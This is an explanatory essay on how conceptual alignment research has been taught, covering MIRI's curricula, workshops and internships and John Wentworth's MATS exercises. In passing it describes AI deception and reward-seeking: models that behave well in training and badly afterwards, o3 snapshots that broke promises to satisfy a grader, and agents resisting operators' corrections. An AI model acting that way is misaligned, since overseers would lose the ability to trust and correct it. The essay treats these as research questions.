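# Teaching Conceptual and Theoretical Alignment Research: The Programs That Followed MIRI

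## What is conceptual alignment research, and why is it hard to teach?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people want them to, even when the systems become more capable than their builders. Conceptual alignment researchers try to define this problem precisely and find concepts that could solve it. They mainly make arguments, write definitions and prove theorems, and they run few experiments. Theoretical alignment research is the more mathematical part of this work.

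adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, set this work against a second kind. (The name is the forum handle of Adam Shimi, who a year later ran Refine, an incubator for conceptual researchers.) Conceptual research clears up confused notions, such as deception or power-seeking in AI systems, and looks for ways to handle the problems that then come into view. Applied research tests those ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields such as deep learning to the purpose. The division sorts pieces of research, and one person can do both.

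### The branches, with a question from each

Power-seeking is a good first example. The question is whether an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to gather resources and resist its operators' corrections. A conceptual researcher can make some progress just by arguing that more resources help with nearly every goal, and that an agent that lets someone change its goal will probably not achieve its current one. A theoretical researcher would define "goal" and "power" mathematically and try to prove for which goals the claim holds. The theorem is only as good as those definitions, and whether they capture the original concern is again a conceptual question.

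Agent foundations, a research line that began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), seeks a mathematical account of how agents reason, decide, hold goals and exist inside the world they act on. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out its early agenda, which includes the ontology identification problem. Suppose someone scores an AI by how much diamond the world contains after it has acted. Diamond is easy to define as a particular arrangement of atoms, but the AI's model of the world need not contain anything labelled "atom". The model may be a large program that predicts observations well, and if it models quantum physics, the programmer's notion of an atom may have no neat counterpart in it. The problem is how to find the diamond in such a model. It is harder still when the goal is "flourishing humans",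 which nobody can define as an arrangement of atoms.

They also had an example of what an answer to such a question looks like. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an idealised predictor that sees one bit at a time and guesses the next. His theory specifies which worlds the predictor considers (every computable one), how it weighs them (simpler ones count for more) and how to score it (by its predictions). The theory assumes that the predictor is outside the world it predicts. A real AI runs inside its world, so it should consider only worlds that contain it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent theory for an agent of this kind, but they had no formal description of that set of worlds, or of what "simpler" should mean over it.

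Prosaic alignment assumes that developers will build advanced AI with roughly today's machine-learning methods. One current question is whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to follow its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, over the people who built it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot further on invented documents, which described a grader that rewards finishing the task for one copy and honesty for the other. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures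 were 40% and 24%.

Research can be both prosaic and conceptual. The experiment rests on a conceptual observation: a model whose goal is its grader's approval behaves identically to one that shares its developers' goals, as long as both goals favor the same actions. People had worked out the extreme case, a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards, by argument in 2019. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, replying to adamShimi, suggested classifying research by whether it concerns today's AI or novel AI, and by whether it is done on whiteboards or in code. Arguments about deceptive neural networks are then prosaic whiteboard work, while the software experiments that MIRI began in 2017, outside mainstream machine learning, are code but not prosaic.

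### MIRI and the two forums

MIRI is a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013. According to adamShimi, MIRI was pretty much the whole field at about that time.

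Much of the field's literature consists of posts on two websites. LessWrong is a community blog on reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky started in 2009. The Alignment Forum is its smaller sister site for alignment research, where only approved members can post directly. Machine-learning conferences almost never publish conceptual work, as adamShimi observed, so a newcomer cannot follow the usual route of reading the proceedings and submitting a paper. The field depended instead on the few newcomers who had "bashed their heads long enough against the Alignment Forum" to understand what was going on. Applied alignment grew much faster, partly because universities already teach the programming and machine learning it needs.

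MIRI passed on its skill largely through personal contact, and has since stopped doing most of this work. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that it was parting ways with its agent foundations team. MIRI (2025) lists communications and governance teams, both working to halt the race to superintelligence, and a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. Others now do most of the training of new conceptual researchers.

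### No agreed textbook

Researchers often call the field pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from the agent foundations research group Dovetail, explains that such a field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress.

Soares and Fallenstein give a historical example of reasoning about a problem without the concept needed to solve it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, arguing that no mechanism could play chess. He reasoned that gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. The essay is clever, but its conclusion is wrong because Poe lacked a concept that Claude Shannon supplied in 1950, when he described chess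 as a search through a branching tree of possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, so Shannon's idea was not itself a working chess program, but it showed what such a program would have to approximate.

If alignment researchers are where Poe was, teaching them what is already known won't give them the theory they need. A school in 1836 could have taught chess and clockwork, but its pupils would still have lacked the idea of a game tree. The analogy favours Soares and Fallenstein's case, since in chess the theory came before the machines. They grant that in many fields working applications came first, but argue that nobody should count on this order where mistakes can kill people.

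Students in a settled field such as complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, learn a few standard types of result and can then place a new paper without knowing who wrote it. In conceptual alignment, by contrast, the teacher has to choose which concepts to start from, and that choice already answers part of what the students are supposed to find out. But Dovetail also reports general agreement on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm, so a teacher could organise a course around those problems and leave the methods open.

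The mathematics is the part a university could readily teach, but it can also mislead learners. According to adamShimi, several people concluded from MIRI's work that they needed very advanced mathematics before they could contribute anything, and adamShimi once thought so too. Both adamShimi and Bensinger reject this. In their view, the aim is to become less confused, and a formal model is a tool for that. But the model looks so much more like research than the fuzzy intuition behind it that learners can easily end up working on the model for its own sake.

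### Slow feedback

An idea in this field can look good for years and then fail. From 2017 to 2020, MIRI put its main effort into a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI quoted this judgment in its next strategy update, some three years later. Even people with full knowledge of the work took more than three years to reach this judgment, and they were reporting a loss of hope rather than the failure of any single test.

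Agent foundations took longer and ended less clearly. The leadership let the team go eleven years after MIRI made the work a priority. A MIRI employee commented under the newsletter that the leaders did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, and added that they personally thought its existence did more good than harm. Another commenter thought the research might be critical. If informed people cannot agree after a decade, nobody can tell a trainee in the third month whether an idea was good, even if the sceptics are right that the research was unproductive.

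Prosaic work is easier for learners in this respect. Someone who runs an experiment like the one on o3 gets a numerical result and can learn from it even if it is disappointing. Prosaic work also gives a program some legible output, such as a paper or a benchmark result, that outsiders can readily assess. A summer program in conceptual research has to judge its trainees and itself in some other way.

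### Skill that resists writing down

The third difficulty is tacit knowledge, a term that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave to skill that a person has but cannot fully put into words. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist knows how to stay upright but usually cannot explain how, and can still ride even if the explanation that comes to mind is false.

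Polanyi thought that much intellectual skill works the same way. Medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to students until they have learnt to apply it to patients, which they can do only by practising under a teacher's guidance. Medicine is closer to alignment research than riding a bicycle is, though the comparison makes alignment research seem a little more settled than it is. A medical teacher usually knows what the patient has, or will find out, while a teacher of conceptual research is often guessing too, although with more training than the student.

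The tacit skill that people in this field talk about most is research taste, the ability to judge which problems and ideas are worth pursuing before results are in. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a test of AI-written research proposals, defines it similarly, as judgment about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. The test scores a proposal by how closely it matches what the same research community later published. This is a sensible measure for an established field, but it suits conceptual alignment research poorly, because the hope there is that somebody will find what the community has missed. In *Two rules for good research taste*, agarriga offers two rules but says that nobody can effectively pass taste on without direct experience.

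It is unclear whether experienced researchers share a taste that they could pass on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model, and estimated how often their preferences between two proposals matched. Agreement was 53% before any discussion, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It was 68% after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only strongly held judgments. It reached 77% on a final set of 92 pairs of proposals in which one had scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale.

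So researchers do share some taste, mostly about the clear cases. All the proposals were for empirical work, where results will eventually correct a bad judgment, and agreement about conceptual ideas may well be lower. But several machine-written answers to one question may differ less in quality than real ideas do, which would lower the measured agreement. The rise in agreement after discussion is more interesting for a teacher. Some of it came from the filter for strong confidence, and some of the early disagreement came from misreading. But the rise suggests that researchers can put enough of their taste into words to change a colleague's mind.

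### Two answers

One way to address these difficulties is apprenticeship. The learner works beside an experienced researcher without a written syllabus, sees which ideas the researcher drops and why, and gets corrections along the way. This takes a lot of the researcher's time, and experienced researchers are scarce. The learner is also likely to absorb the researcher's picture of the problem along with the skill, which is a drawback when nobody knows whose picture is right.

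The other answer is an explicit curriculum, a written sequence of topics or exercises that someone other than its author could run. Polanyi is less hostile to this than people who quote him tend to assume. He noted that motion studies, which break a physical skill into separate movements, can be useful in training. An exercise that isolates one step of research, such as turning a vague worry into a definition, would be the intellectual counterpart. But he added that nobody acquires a skill just by learning its parts, because the learner must also discover the knack of combining them.

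Real programs mix the two. Even the ones with the most written material employ mentors, and even the mentors set readings and exercises. These are the main programs since 2022:

- **From 2022:** John Wentworth's stream at MATS, a program that places trainees in groups ("streams") under one mentor each; Wentworth, an independent researcher, added written exercises.
- **From 2022:** the PIBBSS fellowship, for researchers from other sciences who want to apply their expertise to alignment.
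- **August to October 2022:** Refine, a three-month incubator for new conceptual ideas at Conjecture, an AI safety company.
- **2026:** Iliad, which teaches theoretical alignment as a course.
- **2026:** AFFINE, a residential seminar in a Bohemian chateau where participants did much of the teaching themselves.

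## How did MIRI train its researchers?

From 2015 to 2020, MIRI taught through a reading guide, research workshops, a yearly summer program, internships and short courses for programmers. Personal contact mattered most when MIRI was choosing people and after they had joined. Some of this training could fairly be called informal apprenticeship, although MIRI expected even new researchers to use their own judgement about what to work on.

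### The reading guide

Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* sets out what someone should study to become a MIRI researcher. Most of the text dates from 2015. The guide replaced an older course list that had started Soares on the way to MIRI.

The guide opens with textbooks on set theory, logic, computability and probability, often with chapter numbers. The student then picks one of six research areas to study in depth. One is logical uncertainty, which Soares introduces with the example of a box where a ball goes in through one chute and comes out through one of two others. Someone may know exactly what machine is inside and how it works, but not have time to work out where the ball will come out. Standard probability theory doesn't cover this kind of ignorance, because it assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. A real AI would face the problem whenever it reasoned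 about a program too complicated to trace. The guide then lists background chapters, an introductory paper and four papers on partial approaches, which bring the reader to the open problem.

This was an explicit curriculum that people could follow without meeting Soares. He told them to skip what they knew, replace any textbook they disliked, and not "grind away for the sake of grinding away".

It became outdated, though. It still includes the statement that no formal theory of logical uncertainty exists, although MIRI's researchers made a major advance in 2016 with logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. One researcher who joined MIRI in 2015 admitted years later to having read basically none of the books on the list, but believed that Soares had learned a lot of mathematics from them. The same researcher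 advised people to talk to someone at MIRI before spending two years on the mathematics and then asking for a job.

Scott Garrabrant, who came to lead MIRI's agent foundations research, added problem sets called *Fixed Point Exercises*. MIRI wrote in *2018 in review* (2019) that it expected them to be among its most useful publications of that year. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. For example, if a pollster's forecast sways some of the voters who read it, a forecast that is still right after publication is a fixed point. An agent that predicts its own behaviour has a similar problem, since the prediction may change what it does. Garrabrant advised students to take the introductory class in every branch of mathematics and to learn enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. He had found the later classes much less helpful.

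Soares described two routes into MIRI. People could attend a workshop and get to know the staff in person, or they could solve an open problem from the research forum and post the result. He warned that the forum was hard to follow because its contributors were writing for colleagues who already shared their background. The second route narrowed from 2018, when MIRI began keeping most of its new research unpublished because, as its staff have explained, they feared that publishing might speed up progress towards superintelligence. Reading published work was then not enough to catch up with the research that MIRI's leaders found most exciting.

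### Workshops and summer fellows

In the summer of 2015 MIRI hosted six research workshops. Over the year it also sponsored 36 MIRIx events, held by local groups that met to work on alignment. In *2015 in review*, Malo Bourgon (2016) credited the summer's events with two job offers. One went to Mihály Bárász, who had still not joined a year later, and the other to Garrabrant, who started in December 2015. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) also credited a fundraiser that had just brought in $629,123, so MIRI made the offers partly because it could now afford the hires.

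An episode from the first of the 2015 workshops shows what people could learn there. Garrabrant proposed an informal conjecture about counterfactuals. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so it's unclear what it means to suppose it had given a different one. An agent that is itself a program needs an answer to this before it can compare its options. Garrabrant's conjecture connected the answer to the lengths of proofs. He later revised it, and Sam Eisenstat, another contributor to MIRI's research, showed that both versions were false.

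Newcomers to conceptual research rarely get such a definite answer. Garrabrant got one because the idea was already close to mathematics. Eisenstat's refutation showed that the conjecture was wrong, but not whether counterfactuals were the right thing to study. Garrabrant still had to rely on his own or other people's taste to judge that.

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program was longer and more organised. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer reasoning. The first program, in 2015, lasted three weeks and produced one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes the second, a 16-day program with 14 attendees, from undergraduates to assistant professors. It began with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and three days of joint work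 on research topics. The last three days combined forecasting practice, one-on-one conversations with MIRI researchers, discussions of how to think about security, and planning.

MIRI also hosted a 22-day colloquium that summer for more than 50 people from universities and industry. Attendees, including established scientists, liked it but said it needed more structure, and MIRI decided to make such events shorter and more focused.

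The summer program became much harder to get into. MIRI (2018) reported over 170 applications for 30 places that year, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. According to *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, the 2018 program (briefly renamed) was free and lasted 18 days. It was more mathematical than the previous one. At the end, participants published many blog posts, including one on conceptual problems with utility functions, the standard way of representing an agent's preferences as numbers. MIRI thought the fellows had explored alignment problems in more depth than earlier groups, but gave no measure of this.

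*MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, the 2019 announcement, lists four abilities that the organisers hoped to improve in about two weeks. One was "generative research skill", which is close to research taste and included finding a good question, spotting promising threads and working well with others. The organisers' method was to have participants work on open questions with MIRI staff for several days.

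It's hard to tell how much the summer programs taught people and how much they found people who were already good. MIRI generally hired agent foundations researchers from among people it had got to know at such events, on visits or through its other channels. By 2018 it was rejecting more than four in five program applicants, so the fellows were already a strong group when they arrived. The hires show that the programs worked as recruitment, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a typical fellow left as a better researcher.

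### From intern to mentor

Evan Hubinger is the best example of MIRI training a researcher through apprenticeship. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2018) named him among the MIRI interns at a joint workshop in August 2018. MIRI hosted nine interns that year, for about two and a half months each, at a cost of around $170,000. Six of them attended the summer fellows program and also pursued their own research. By the following spring, MIRI wanted to hire three of the nine and had made formal offers to two.

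The interns' tasks included writing up early research on subsystem alignment, the problem that part of an AI system may come to pursue its own goals. Hubinger wrote a paper on this problem, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators. It contains the 2019 argument about models that behave well in training and badly afterwards. MIRI hired Hubinger that year. By 2020 he was himself mentoring two newcomers, Mark Xu and Adam Shimi. Shimi later ran Refine.

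Hubinger had gone from intern to mentor in two years. Xu's work with him produced an essay on whether the standard method of training neural networks leads to deceptive alignment, a question from Hubinger's own paper. This fits the idea that apprentices learn their teacher's view of the problem along with the teacher's skill. Here the question looks useful, since it has become more pressing, but Xu would have taken it up just as readily if it had been a dead end.

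### Workshops for programmers

After 2017 MIRI mainly needed engineers, because its new research involved building software, much of it in the programming language Haskell. In late 2017 it set out to hire about ten research staff within two years. It looked for them at a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), again run with CFAR. Each workshop lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all expenses. Participants heard about AI risk, learned some reasoning techniques and got to know the work of MIRI and other safety teams.

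MIRI ran eight AIRCS workshops in 2018. One participant joined full-time, four took internships, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI (2019) wrote that the people it hired or gave job trials typically came from these workshops. By then it had added eight research staff, with a ninth due in February, for a total of 20. It planned ten workshops for 2020, but the pandemic stopped them. They did not resume, mainly because MIRI had by then dropped the research programs they had recruited for.

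Five days is too short to train anyone in conceptual research, and most of these workshops did not try to, but the staff did teach one directly relevant idea. They asked participants to distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can state and check piece by piece, from tacit knowledge. In mathematics, knowledge of whether a proof is valid is explicit, while a sense of which theorems are worth proving is mostly tacit. The staff had seen some people dismiss their hunches as worthless and so never develop an original idea, and others treat a hunch as an established fact and build on it. They wanted participants to develop and test their hunches without counting them as knowledge in the meantime. After about a year of teaching this, the staff thought it helped.

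The workshops were also part of MIRI's hiring process. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) directed readers to a review by the logician Arthur Milchior, who had been through both the workshop and MIRI's application process, and to a discussion with MIRI and CFAR staff that followed. Combining teaching with hiring makes the teaching harder, because people learn this kind of research partly by admitting what confuses them, and someone who hopes for a job has a reason to hide confusion.

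### Learning on the job

MIRI had little hierarchy, and its leaders wanted researchers to form their own view of the alignment problem. In 2019 they wrote that they did not expect everyone to agree, and that researchers followed their own models and taste, particularly in the mathematical work. New MIRI researchers had far more freedom, and probably less instruction, than traditional apprentices, who spend years on work assigned by a master before choosing their own.

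Newcomers did get the chance to watch and join in. Soares said that while working on the 2017 research directions, he and his colleagues would run into a difficulty, stare at it for hours, and then realise they had been thinking about it in the wrong way. Sometimes they noticed that three apparently different problems all required the same tool, such as order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison. A published paper normally presents the tool and leaves out the hours of confusion, so a newcomer would have to be there to see how the researchers found it.

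But it's not clear that what they saw was worth copying. In 2019 Soares reported feeling less confused every week, although he was disappointed at how few concrete results there were. A year later he and Yudkowsky had given up on this research as their main effort. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares said he didn't know whether the problem was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. If an experienced researcher can feel less confused every week on a project that then fails, a trainee who learns to judge progress by that feeling may be learning the wrong thing.

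The other main part of the training was conversation, usually in very small groups. John Wentworth's *MATS Models* (2022) attributes to Soares the view that turning an intuition into mathematics takes at most two people. MIRI's staff had also noticed that small research retreats led to an unusual number of productive conversations. During the pandemic, many of them moved to quieter areas and lived and worked together in groups. They found this surprisingly helpful, because they got feedback sooner and changed direction more often. They liked the arrangement so much that MIRI considered leaving Berkeley to make something like it permanent. It is harder to say whether it improved the research, because the biggest change of direction it led to was the decision to stop the main project.

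### A stream at MATS

In late 2022 Soares and another alignment researcher, Vivek Hebbar, offered a stream at MATS on consequentialist cognition, meaning thought that chooses actions by their expected results. Applicants had to attempt at least one set of research problems, and one option was to try to solve the alignment problem itself under some simplifying assumptions. This resembles MIRI's second route for newcomers, in which they proved themselves on an open problem before anyone had taught them much.

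The trainees started with remote training and a short research project, and those who continued came to Berkeley. MATS arranged stipends of $6,000 for the first part and $16,000 for the second, and held seminars and workshops two or three times a week. Mentors chose the initial research topics, but trainees were supposed to develop their own direction as the program went on.

MATS trainees had much less contact with their mentors than new researchers at MIRI, who might share an office or even a house with senior colleagues. MATS told trainees to expect one or two hours a week with their mentors, plus messages in between. With so little time, a mentor can't rely on the trainee learning by watching, and has to explain more of the skill in words or leave it out.

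### Can the skill be passed on?

The guide and the summer programs make sense only if people can learn at least part of this skill from others. Soares and Yudkowsky have since become far more pessimistic about what human researchers can achieve. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) reported that both think humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They think people should first become more intelligent, for example by uploading (copying a human mind onto a computer), and that these smarter successors should then work on the problem.

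This claim is about how hard alignment is, and it's compatible with thinking that training makes researchers better. But it implies that even the best-trained people alive would probably fall short. MIRI's lack of success is consistent with that view, though it is equally consistent with the other explanations Soares left open in 2020, such as a flaw in the theory.

Commenters on the update raised two objections. The first was that uploading is probably many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI may be only a few years away. The second was that MIRI would probably gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. The second objection is more serious for anyone running a training program, because the people most likely to be discouraged are those who take MIRI's opinion seriously.

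### The team leaves

The agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this type of work to yield significant results in the time available. Senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, with its own restricted funding, but decided against both.

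One reader of the announcement asked why an organisation that wants to halt AI development wouldn't sponsor the research that a halt is supposed to leave time for. The employee who cited the leaders' lack of hope was answering this question, and added that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. The commenter now thought the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in the work and let them raise their own money and set their own agenda.

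No such organisation was ready to take the team's former members. Supporters set up AFFINE (Agent Foundations Field Network), which applied for funding on behalf of several of them but received relatively little, and most of them applied separately. Abram Demski, who had worked with Garrabrant for years, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) still having no funding more than a month after the team ended. The decision process, and later grant applications and job hunting, had also taken up much of Demski's research time in 2024. People hoping to enter the field could no longer join a team at MIRI.

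In a later discussion of MIRI's finances, a MIRI employee giving a personal opinion called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas have become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

MIRI now works mainly to persuade governments and the public. Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. In a first-anniversary post of the same title, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) were still campaigning and gave away 1,000 copies. Exame's interview with Soares, *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), presents the book as the point when he gave up on a technical solution. He wants the United States and China to track advanced AI chips as closely as the material for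 nuclear weapons.

MIRI still trains people, but for this newer work. Its technical governance team planned an eight-week fellowship for early 2026 that paid $1,200 a week. According to MIRI, fellows would spend the first week choosing a clearly defined project from a list or designing their own, then spend the other seven working on it, mostly from home, with guidance from the team.

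## What did John Wentworth's MATS stream teach?

John Wentworth used his MATS stream to teach general research skills, such as turning a vague idea into a definition, through short exercises that trainees did in pairs and small groups. He ran it twice in 2022, the second time as a six-week online course. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he described living on grants, setting his own agenda and publishing most of his work on LessWrong. Unlike MIRI, Wentworth had no team that newcomers could join, so he had to find another way to train the colleagues he wanted.

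### MATS in 2022

MATS, originally the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program, began in late 2021 as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) describes the plan for the following summer. Trainees would spend four weeks on online reading and discussion, at about ten hours a week, then two weeks on a trial project with a mentor and, if that went well, eight weeks in Berkeley. The winter round, in which Soares also had a stream, began with six weeks of online training at 10 to 20 hours a week, according to *SERI MATS Program* (2022). Two months in Berkeley followed, and some trainees could stay on for another two months there or in London.

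The organisers believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn alignment theory, and that a reading list alone was worse for many people. Mentors' time was their scarcest resource, so they would rather risk turning away a strong applicant than admit a weak one. Each mentor wrote their own selection questions.

They also let mentors change the program to suit themselves. Wentworth used this freedom to test his ideas about how to produce strong researchers. The founders had designed the program around apprenticeship, but through his stream it came to include one of the field's most detailed written curricula.

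### A trial with one apprentice

Wentworth had tried apprenticeship first. In *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), he explained why he wanted to train someone instead of looking for someone who already had the skills. If a researcher needs six unrelated skills and one person in ten has each, only one person in a million has all six. Teaching all six should take at most about six times as long as teaching one, provided learning one skill doesn't make another harder. Wentworth thought most schools and companies select people when they should be training them, at least for problems nobody understands yet.

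He also thought that such problems resemble one another across fields, because specialists would already have made headway if specialist knowledge were enough to solve them. An apprentice could therefore practise on problems outside alignment, which Wentworth considered a difficult place to start. Because many of the skills are tacit, he wanted the apprentice to watch him work and get feedback, ideally every day.

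The apprentice was Aysajan, a business school lecturer in Canada with a doctorate in operations research. He had posted on LessWrong to ask whether anyone would take him on. Wentworth had planned to choose someone more or less at random from people with basic technical skills, so that he could repeat the experiment if it worked. He thought Aysajan's background was typical enough, but noted that few people would have written such a post.

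Aysajan, for example, read lists of unsolved problems and looked for systems other than probability that satisfy the assumptions of Cox's theorem, a standard justification for the rules of probability. He and Wentworth also discussed how to model a change in India's farm subsidies, which Aysajan was already studying. Wentworth set no measure of success in advance because he expected a good result to be obvious.

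In September 2022, Wentworth told a reader that the main idea, regular practice on hard problems, had never properly got going. He blamed this partly on having given Aysajan too much freedom to choose problems, and thought he should have assigned them at first. He had also taught things in the wrong order, covering a lot of technical material before he noticed that Aysajan needed practice in picturing a concrete example of whatever they were discussing. By then, Wentworth thought this skill greatly increased what people got out of technical study.

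A commenter on the original post reported a better result with an apprentice in a completely different field, who became world-class. But the commenter had selected that apprentice more strictly. We can't learn much from either case about how well training works on an ordinary candidate.

Wentworth got more out of the trial as a teacher. He had tried about half of his MATS exercises with Aysajan, and he designed several others to fix weaknesses he had seen in him. In the comments, he had described two uses of a mentor. One is to speed up learning that is also possible from books or projects, by spotting mistakes as they happen and explaining the general pattern behind them. The other is to pass on skills so familiar to the mentor that they go unnoticed, which the learner can pick up only by watching. Picturing examples seems to have started as a skill of this second kind. Once Wentworth noticed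 that it was missing, he could write an exercise for it.

### Where the information comes from

Wentworth set out the theory behind his MATS course in *MATS Models*. A theory that answers 20 independent yes-or-no questions about how the world works is one of about a million possible theories. With 40 questions, it is one of about a trillion. Nearly all of these theories are false or useless, so a researcher needs a great deal of information to find a good one. Wentworth measures this information in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates, and he asks of any research method where it gets its bits.

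Experiments can supply plenty of them. But the world has so many variables that testing every combination would take exponentially many experiments, so blind experimenting runs into the same problem as blind guessing. The researcher needs some theory to know which measurement would rule out a large part of the possibilities. Wentworth took an example from Jason Crawford's history of the transistor. The transistor's inventors noticed something odd about semiconductors, developed a theory to explain it and built a device based on the theory. When the device didn't behave as predicted, they had a new oddity to explain.

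The argument also affects which experiments to run, because a test that only shows whether one hypothesis is true gives at most one bit of information. Wentworth preferred measurements that give a useful view of the system, which can answer the original question and might also reveal something nobody had asked about. He wanted these experiments to be fast, because a theorist who gets feedback in a day can correct more mistakes than one who waits a month.

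This resembles an argument for prosaic alignment, where experiments are easy to run, but Wentworth was looking for general properties of the systems that selection processes produce, whether by natural selection or by neural network training. If such properties exist, a bacterium, a market, or a small network trained in an afternoon can provide evidence about future AI. If advanced AI systems have little in common with any of these, the experiments will still give plenty of information, but little of it will apply to them. The whole approach depends on advanced AI sharing these properties, which three weeks of exercises could not test.

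The counting argument also explains how to choose between theories better than it explains how people come up with them. Poe could have watched the Mechanical Turk play a thousand games without thinking of a game tree. For coming up with theories, Wentworth turned to Soares.

### A team of three

In Wentworth's paraphrase, which he hadn't checked with Soares, Soares claims that at most two people can work together to turn an intuition into mathematics. The second person acts as a facilitator, who asks for examples and repeats the idea back to the person who had it, but does not suggest solutions or point out flaws. Wentworth's reason is that an intuition is fragile before it has been made precise. If the facilitator offers a clearer idea, it can easily replace the original without either person noticing.

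He called the person in this role a "distillitator", a name he got from Eli Tyre, who had combined "distiller" and "facilitator". A distiller writes clear explanations of other people's research. Wentworth thought both jobs depend on keeping track of what another person is picturing. The questions that help a facilitator understand an idea also show what a reader will need in order to understand it.

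Each team at MATS therefore had a theorist, an experimentalist and a distillitator. Wentworth thought that at most three people could actively work on the same thing at once. A fourth usually added nothing, and a team of five tended to split into smaller groups. Working with Aysajan and then with the MATS teams had also persuaded him that, for the same amount of his attention, three people working full-time in the same room stayed far more focused than people in other arrangements.

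In 2021 Wentworth had hoped to train one person in all the necessary skills. He now thought it hard to find people with even two of the three main ones (theory, experiment and writing), so he divided the work among a team. He didn't want the roles to be rigid. The theorist, for instance, had to make sure the mathematics got done, but anyone on the team could do it, and Wentworth encouraged all three members to try each other's work.

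He expected experimentalists to be the easiest to recruit, because machine-learning experience shows up on a CV. Good writing is also fairly easy to check. Theorists are the hardest to recognise, since people with promising ideas are often bad at explaining them. The facilitator helps with this too, because a theorist who can't explain an idea alone may be able to explain it to a patient questioner. But a program has to admit the theorist first, and MATS chose people largely by their written answers.

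### Two versions of the course

In summer 2022 the training lasted three weeks. The exercises ranged from listing everything one knows about a topic to estimating how long a program will take to run. In one session, about 15 people proposed strategies for aligning AI in a shared document and tried to break each other's proposals. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants found the document unmanageable. He thought most newcomers wasted years on approaches that could not work, and hoped the exercise would show them much sooner which problems kept coming back.

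Wentworth said participants reported getting a lot out of doing each exercise once, but he didn't claim to know that the training worked. He had no idea how often people should repeat the exercises or whether the skills would last. The course also wasn't ready for just anyone to run. The workshop on designing experiments, for example, had depended heavily on his own feedback to each group.

The longer version came that winter, when the group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour a day. A participant named Rohan described it in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, partly so others could do the exercises.

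| Week | Theme | What the participants did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Introduction | Argued about alignment in changing pairs; proposed and broke alignment strategies; planned programs for an imaginary computer of unlimited speed; predicted where a ball rolling off a ramp would land |
| 2 | Experiment | Discussed posts about the shape of a neural network's error function; measured that shape for a small image classifier; looked for ways in which published experiments could mislead; tried to interpret their own measurements |
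| 3 | Writing | Pictured examples while reading technical texts; wrote an explanation of some mathematics slightly beyond their grasp; asked a partner what the draft made them picture; worked on opening sentences |
| 4 | Theory | Defined the "boundary" of an agent mathematically; found unfamiliar examples of familiar concepts; checked what a definition leaves free to vary; stated a conjecture and tried to prove it |
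| 5 | Strategy | Looked for problems that defeat many alignment strategies; compared strategies with real institutions; invented measuring instruments for alignment; wrote down everything they knew about the subject |
| 6 | Planning | Asked themselves which problems matter most; formed groups and made plans; got Wentworth's comments on the plans; questioned him about his research |

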